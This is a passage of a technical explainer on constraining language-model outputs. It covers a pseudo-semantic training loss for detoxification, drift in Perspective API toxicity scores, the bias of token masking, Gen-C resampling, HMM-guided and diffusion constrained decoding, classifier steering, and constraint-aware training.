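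The comparison with SGEAT is also hard to interpret because SGEAT discards the toxic half of the training texts, while the model with the new loss learns from it. That model's lower toxicity could come from the logical constraint, the extra examples of what not to write, or both.

A simpler penalty on the same toxic texts might work as well. Suppose that every banned word is a single token, and let $b_i$ be the probability of a banned token at position $i$ in the local distribution. The positions are independent, so the constraint probability is the product of the terms $1 - b_i$, and the loss is

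$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log(1 - b_i)$$

Computing this sum requires a circuit only for words that take several tokens, where the model has to avoid a combination rather than a single token. A developer could also apply the formula to the model's ordinary next-token probabilities, which would avoid scoring altered copies of each text. Comparing a model trained that way on the toxic half with SGEAT and the pseudo-semantic loss would show how much the local distribution contributes, but the 2023 comparison doesn't include such a model.

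The shortlist of candidate tokens also takes the result further from the true constraint probability. It holds only the 10 most likely acceptable tokens and 470 toxic ones for each position, which cuts the number of copies for a 20-token text to 9,600. Leaving out most acceptable tokens makes the toxic ones look more likely than they are. For example, if the 10 acceptable tokens hold 60 per cent of the probability at some position and the toxic ones hold 1 per cent, the toxic tokens get 1.6 per cent of the shortlist's probability. This may help training, since it strengthens the penalty.

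The paper does not report how often each model wrote a banned word, which would have been the most direct test because that is what the constraint forbids. Toxicity scores are an imperfect substitute, partly because, as Gehman and colleagues note, toxicity detectors rely heavily on swear words and slurs. A model could get a better score by expressing the same hostility in politer words. In 2020, however, banning the listed words altogether lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability on toxic prompts by only seven points, which is some evidence against this explanation.

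Ahmed and colleagues also used 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts to decide when to stop training. The final results come from the same benchmark, so they could be slightly better than they would be on new prompts.

The results also don't show how well the loss would work on models larger than GPT-2, which was already four years old in 2023. Wang and colleagues tested models with 126 million to 530 billion parameters and found that larger models were about as toxic as smaller ones but harder to detoxify. SGEAT reduced toxic outputs by 37 per cent at 8 billion parameters and by 27 per cent at 530 billion.

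### Changes to Perspective API

Someone who repeated the GPT-2 experiment today would probably get different numbers even with identical models, because Jigsaw has retrained Perspective several times without giving users access to the older versions. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts dataset in February 2023 and found that the number of prompts rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. The toxicity score for the phrase "Are you developing an IoT product" had dropped from 0.78 to 0.02.

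This probably explains why GPT-2 has a toxicity probability of 88 per cent on toxic prompts in the 2020 paper but only 67 per cent in the 2023 one. A reader therefore can't compare the 9.80 per cent for the new loss with figures from older papers. The three models in the 2023 table are easier to compare if Perspective scored them at about the same time. But Pozzobon and colleagues found that rescoring affected some detoxification methods more than others, so even so, a change in the scoring model could alter the gaps between the three.

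The 2023 results also seem to mix two versions of the scale. GPT-2's overall rate fits a dataset in which about 22 per cent of prompts are toxic, as in the original 2020 labels, rather than about 12 per cent, as in the February 2023 labels. Pozzobon and colleagues warn against combining old labels for prompts with new scores for continuations, which in their tests made models look less toxic than using scores from the same date for both.

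Nobody will be able to repeat the toxicity experiment with the original tool after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as Perspective's last day. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides saved scores for 5.9 million texts, including RealToxicityPrompts, but a newly trained model would write new continuations without saved scores. The experiment also used Perspective to divide the training texts into a toxic and a non-toxic half, so a researcher without a copy of that division could not reproduce the training data either.

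Hartmann and colleagues object more generally to using the same tool to filter training data and to evaluate the resulting model, because the model can score well by learning the tool's mistakes. For example, Perspective tends to give African-American English and reclaimed slurs toxicity scores that are too high, so a model trained to avoid such language would look safer when scored with Perspective. The objection applies to both SGEAT and the pseudo-semantic loss. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human ratings where possible, or openly available classifiers with fixed versions. Scoring all three GPT-2 models this way would test more independently whether the loss reduces toxicity.

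## Enforcing the rule while the model generates

A model trained with the pseudo-semantic loss generates text the same way as any other model, so the rule adds no computation after training. But training does not guarantee that outputs follow the rule, as the invalid Warcraft paths showed. Enforcing the rule during generation instead requires no retraining, but it adds computation to every output, and the most common method also distorts the model's output distribution.

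### Token masking and its bias

Most software that makes language models produce structured output, such as function calls in JSON, uses token masking. At each step, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output, sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. The simplest form of token masking is banning specific words.

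*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song et al., 2026) shows the distortion with a model that writes three bits, each 0 or 1 with even odds. The rule requires exactly one bit to be 1. The valid strings, 001, 010 and 100, are equally likely under the model, so each should have probability 1/3. With masking, the first bit is still 0 or 1 with even odds, because either can begin a valid string. If it is 1, the other two bits must be 0, so 100 gets probability 1/2. The other two strings get 1/4 each.

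*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* gives the general formula. If $a_t$ is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step $t$, *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that masking multiplies the probability of a valid output by

$$\frac{1}{a_1 a_2 \cdots a_n}$$

For 100, the permitted token has a probability of 1/2 at both the second and third steps, so masking multiplies the original probability of 1/8 by four. For 001, the mask removes a token only at the last step, so masking multiplies the probability by two. An unbiased method would multiply the probability of every valid output by the same number, here 8/3. Masking therefore favours the outputs for which it removes the most probability during generation. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), 17 of the 32 possible five-bit strings are valid and equally likely, yet masking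 gives one of them, 00000, a probability of 1/2.

In *The Weather in Australia Is Beautiful, the Kangaroos Are TACAS*, an interview with Polgreen (2026), Guy Van den Broeck, a co-author of the pseudo-semantic loss, compares masking to "slamming on the brakes just before driving off a cliff". The interview's title is his example of what most tools would write if a sentence had to end with the conference name "TACAS". The mask does nothing until the last word, when it is too late to write a sentence that leads up to "TACAS". He calls constrained decoding "still unsolved".

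Masking can also fail to produce a valid output. It allows each opening bracket in JSON because the model could close it later, so the model may keep opening brackets until it reaches its length limit. When Dang and colleagues tested masking with a limit of 128 tokens, it produced valid JSON function calls only about 95 per cent of the time.

### How Gen-C works

In 2024, Ahmed and colleagues introduced Gen-C, or locally constrained resampling, which applies the rule to a whole output at once. It reuses the local distribution from the pseudo-semantic loss:

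1. The model writes a sample $\tilde{y}$, which may break the rule.
2. The program builds the local distribution around $\tilde{y}$.
3. It uses a constraint circuit to remove every output that breaks the rule and rescale the rest.
4. It draws a candidate $y$ from what remains, by tracing the circuit down from its final gate and choosing one branch at each OR gate.
5. After repeating these steps several times, it gives each candidate a weight and picks one with probability proportional to the weights.

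The weight corrects for the difference between the local distribution and the model:

$$w = \frac{p(y)\;\tilde{p}_{y}(\tilde{y})}{p(\tilde{y})\;\tilde{p}_{\tilde{y}}(y \mid \alpha)}$$

The denominator is the probability that the program samples $\tilde{y}$ and then draws the candidate $y$. The numerator is the probability of the reverse, in which the model generates $y$ and the program then draws $\tilde{y}$ from the local distribution around $y$.

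In the earlier two-token model, the rule is that the two tokens must match. Around the sample 00, the local distribution gives 0.81 to 00 and 0.01 to 11, so the program draws 00 about 99 per cent of the time. Both candidates have a weight of 0.82. Around the mismatched sample 01, the candidates 00 and 11 are equally likely, and both have a weight of 1.62. Since 90 per cent of samples match, the average weight is 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.90, which is the true probability that the constraint holds.

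The pseudo-semantic loss directly averages the local constraint probabilities, 0.82 and 0.18, while Gen-C first multiplies them by a correction factor. This factor is 1 for the matching samples and 9 for the mismatched ones, because the model writes 00 nine times as often as 01.

The weights don't affect the final choice here, because 00 and 11 are equally likely even without them. They matter if the rule instead bans the output 00, as a word list might ban a two-token word. The table shows how often each method would then return each of the other outputs.

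| Output | Correct share | Masking | Gen-C, one candidate | Gen-C, five candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 82% | 45% | 40% | 76% |
| 01 | 9% | 50% | 30% | 12% |
| 10 | 9% | 5% | 30% | 12% |

With masking, the model starts with 0 half the time, and the mask then forces a 1 where the model would nearly always have written another 0. Gen-C does no better with one candidate, because it has nothing to choose between. With five candidates, it comes fairly close to the correct shares.

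Ahmed and colleagues prove that Gen-C always returns an output that satisfies the rule, however many candidates it draws, because it draws them only from valid outputs. The proof also covers words that a model can split into tokens in more than one way. Gen-C re-splits each candidate in the standard way and gives it zero weight if it then contains a banned word. However, the distribution over valid outputs is correct only in the limit of many candidates.

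### What Gen-C achieved

On the Warcraft maps, Gen-C raised the share of valid paths from 76.6 to 100 per cent and the share of shortest paths from 62.0 to 78.13 per cent. Training with the pseudo-semantic loss reached only 79 per cent valid and 66 per cent shortest paths. Drawing many ordinary samples and resampling among them gave 84.5 per cent valid and 69.1 per cent shortest paths, so part of the improvement comes from having several attempts. Gen-C still missed the shortest path on more than a fifth of the maps, because the constraint does not include path costs.

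For toxicity, Ahmed and colleagues applied Gen-C to Llama3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, and banned a list of offensive words.

| Method | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, other prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 38.30% | 7.60% | 14.45 |
| Word banning | 32.43% | 6.93% | 14.50 |
| Gen-C | 28.00% | 6.35% | 14.50 |

Both methods enforce the same word list but differ in what the model writes instead of the listed words. Word banning can swap one word and leave the sentence hostile, while Gen-C chooses between whole continuations. Neither method noticeably worsened perplexity, which here measures how well a larger model, Llama3-70B, predicts the generated text.

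The comparison leaves out a much simpler method called rejection sampling, in which a program lets the model write freely and starts again whenever a banned word appears. This gives exactly the distribution that Gen-C approximates. As Ahmed and colleagues point out, it is impractical for rules that the model rarely satisfies. But if a model used a banned word in one text out of ten, rejection sampling would need only 1.1 attempts on average. Gen-C needs several samples per output, plus a batch of altered copies of each sample. To save computation, the researchers limited the texts to 20 new tokens, drew five samples for each text and built the local distributions from only the most likely tokens.

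Llama3-8B with Gen-C solved every Sudoku test puzzle, but this is very weak evidence of the model's reasoning ability. Each puzzle has only one valid solution, so once the circuit has removed the invalid grids, the program has only one grid left to draw. A model that assigned digits at random would also score 100 per cent with Gen-C. The paper compares this result with 44.9 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 26.2 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had to solve the puzzles without a circuit. It gives no score for Llama3-8B on its own.

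Those two models are now old, and a neural network can learn to solve much harder puzzles without a constraint circuit. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) describes a specialised network with only 800,000 parameters, trained on 1,000 puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme, a benchmark of hard Sudokus. The network learned to eliminate digits step by step and searched when it got stuck. It solved 99.999 per cent of the benchmark's 422,786 test puzzles. It has no guarantee like Gen-C's, but it gave only 4 wrong answers in 1.27 million attempts, and otherwise solved the puzzle or gave no answer.

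### Looking ahead with a simpler model

Gen-C revises a complete draft, but a program can also steer each token if it can estimate how likely the rest of the text is to satisfy the rule. Dang and colleagues, including Van den Broeck, do this with finite automata and hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves between a fixed number of hidden states and emits a token from each. Its predictions depend only on the current state, so a program can compute exactly how likely the model's output is to satisfy a rule that a finite automaton can check. They train a hidden Markov model on two million generated texts to imitate the language model. During generation, they favour tokens after which the hidden Markov model is more likely to satisfy the rule.

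They also keep the model from running out of space by permitting only tokens that can lead to a valid output within the length limit. This stricter mask made every function call valid. It was 10 per cent slower than unconstrained generation, compared with 8 per cent for ordinary masking. Adding the hidden Markov model made generation three to ten times slower.

The gains in accuracy were modest. All the methods wrote several texts in parallel and repeatedly resampled them, which reduces the bias of masking. With 16 parallel texts, ordinary masking produced the correct JSON function call 69.7 per cent of the time, and the full method 71.6 per cent. With eight parallel texts on a test of SQL database queries, ordinary masking scored 67.2 per cent, the stricter mask 69.0 and the full method 69.1. A developer could get nearly all of the improvement on SQL from the stricter mask, without the hidden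 Markov model. The SQL test had only 500 questions, so the stricter mask got just nine more right than ordinary masking.

Hidden Markov models also tend to lose information about the context. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a standard hidden Markov model makes almost the same predictions after "they fired the coach after just one" as it does when "coach" is replaced by "employee". The paper's method sets the probabilities of the hidden states using the language model's own representation of the text so far, which adds only 14 per cent to generation time.

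Diffusion language models don't need a separate approximation at each step. They start with a fully masked text and fill it in over several steps, predicting all the missing positions independently each time. The prediction at each step is therefore a fully factorised distribution, which a program can combine exactly with a finite automaton. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, used this to raise a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a function-calling test from 63.9 to 71.5 per cent, while adding less than 5 per cent to the running time. But being exact at each step doesn't make the final distribution exact, for much the same reason as with token masking. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) describes how to measure the remaining bias by comparing the method's outputs with those of rejection sampling.

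### Rules without a word list

No word list can define toxicity, so Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, replace the logical formula with a classifier, a neural network that scores a text for toxicity. For each likely next token, their method, SConE, drafts a continuation and builds a probability distribution over texts close to the draft. It runs the classifier once, on the draft, and uses the classifier's gradient to estimate the average score of the nearby texts, because scoring them all would take far too long. It then raises the probability of tokens that lead to better scores.

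On a model with one billion parameters, SConE reduced toxicity probability on toxic prompts from 64.5 per cent to zero. A simpler method, which generates several texts and keeps the one with the best score, reduced it to 4.5 per cent. However, the same classifier steered the model and scored the results, so the experiment shows only that SConE is better at satisfying this classifier. People might still find some of the texts toxic. SConE also can't guarantee that a text will be non-toxic, since it only changes token probabilities. With the goal reversed, SConE increased toxicity probability to 99.5 per cent on toxic prompts and 88 per cent on the others.

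### Constraints written by language models

Where logic does suit the task, someone still has to write the formula. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, tested whether open-weight language models could write it from an English description. They compared the outputs each formula allowed with those the correct formula allowed. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, had an average F1 score of 0.786, where 1 means the two sets are identical. In its best set-up, it produced a usable formula for all 18 tasks and an exactly correct one for 16, including Sudoku. Its formula for Warcraft paths allowed 1.75 times as many outputs as it should have.

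Formulas that were too loose were more common than formulas that were too strict, and they did less harm. The network can still learn from its training data to avoid invalid outputs that the formula allows. But if a strictly enforced formula wrongly excludes a valid output, the system can never produce it. One smaller model wrote a formula that allowed only 2 per cent of the valid outputs for a task, and the F1 score of the resulting predictions fell by 0.11. A wrong formula does less harm when used as a training penalty, because it only makes the excluded outputs less likely.

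### Whether to train, enforce or do both

If a program will enforce a rule anyway, teaching it to the model may be a waste of effort. Kim (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Training*, makes this argument for programming languages, where software can check which tokens are permitted next. Let $p(S)$ be the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens, and $p(y)$ the probability of the correct one. The ordinary training loss then has two parts:

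$$-\log p(y) = -\log p(S) \;-\; \log \frac{p(y)}{p(S)}$$

The first part, $-\log p(S)$, is the semantic loss for the rule "the next token is permitted". Kim drops it and keeps only the second part, which compares permitted tokens with one another. For example, suppose a program has defined only the variable `x`, and the model gives `x` a probability of 0.6 and the undefined names `y` and `z` 0.2 each. The ordinary loss is 0.51, but Kim's loss is zero, because the mask will remove `y` and `z`.

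Kim proves that a model can then be smaller. If the permitted names can be any $m$ from a large enough pool, the model's last hidden layer needs a width of at least $2m$ to learn both parts, but only $m - 1$ to learn the second. In an experiment with 12 permitted names out of 61, a model trained on the second part alone was almost perfect at a width of 11. An ordinary model was less accurate even at a width of 64, including when compared on only the permitted names.

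These were small models trained on artificial data. The approach works only if the mask always runs, because the model never learns to avoid forbidden tokens by itself. It also requires training texts that satisfy the rule, which is reasonable for working computer programs but not for a ban on offensive words in text from the web.

Teaching a model the rule is useful even when a program will enforce it. If the mask removes only tokens that cannot lead to a valid output, it changes only outputs that would have broken the rule. For a model that obeys the rule 99 per cent of the time, that is at most 1 per cent of outputs, so the bias that masking introduces has little effect. A training penalty that raises the constraint probability could therefore make even the simplest form of enforcement more accurate.
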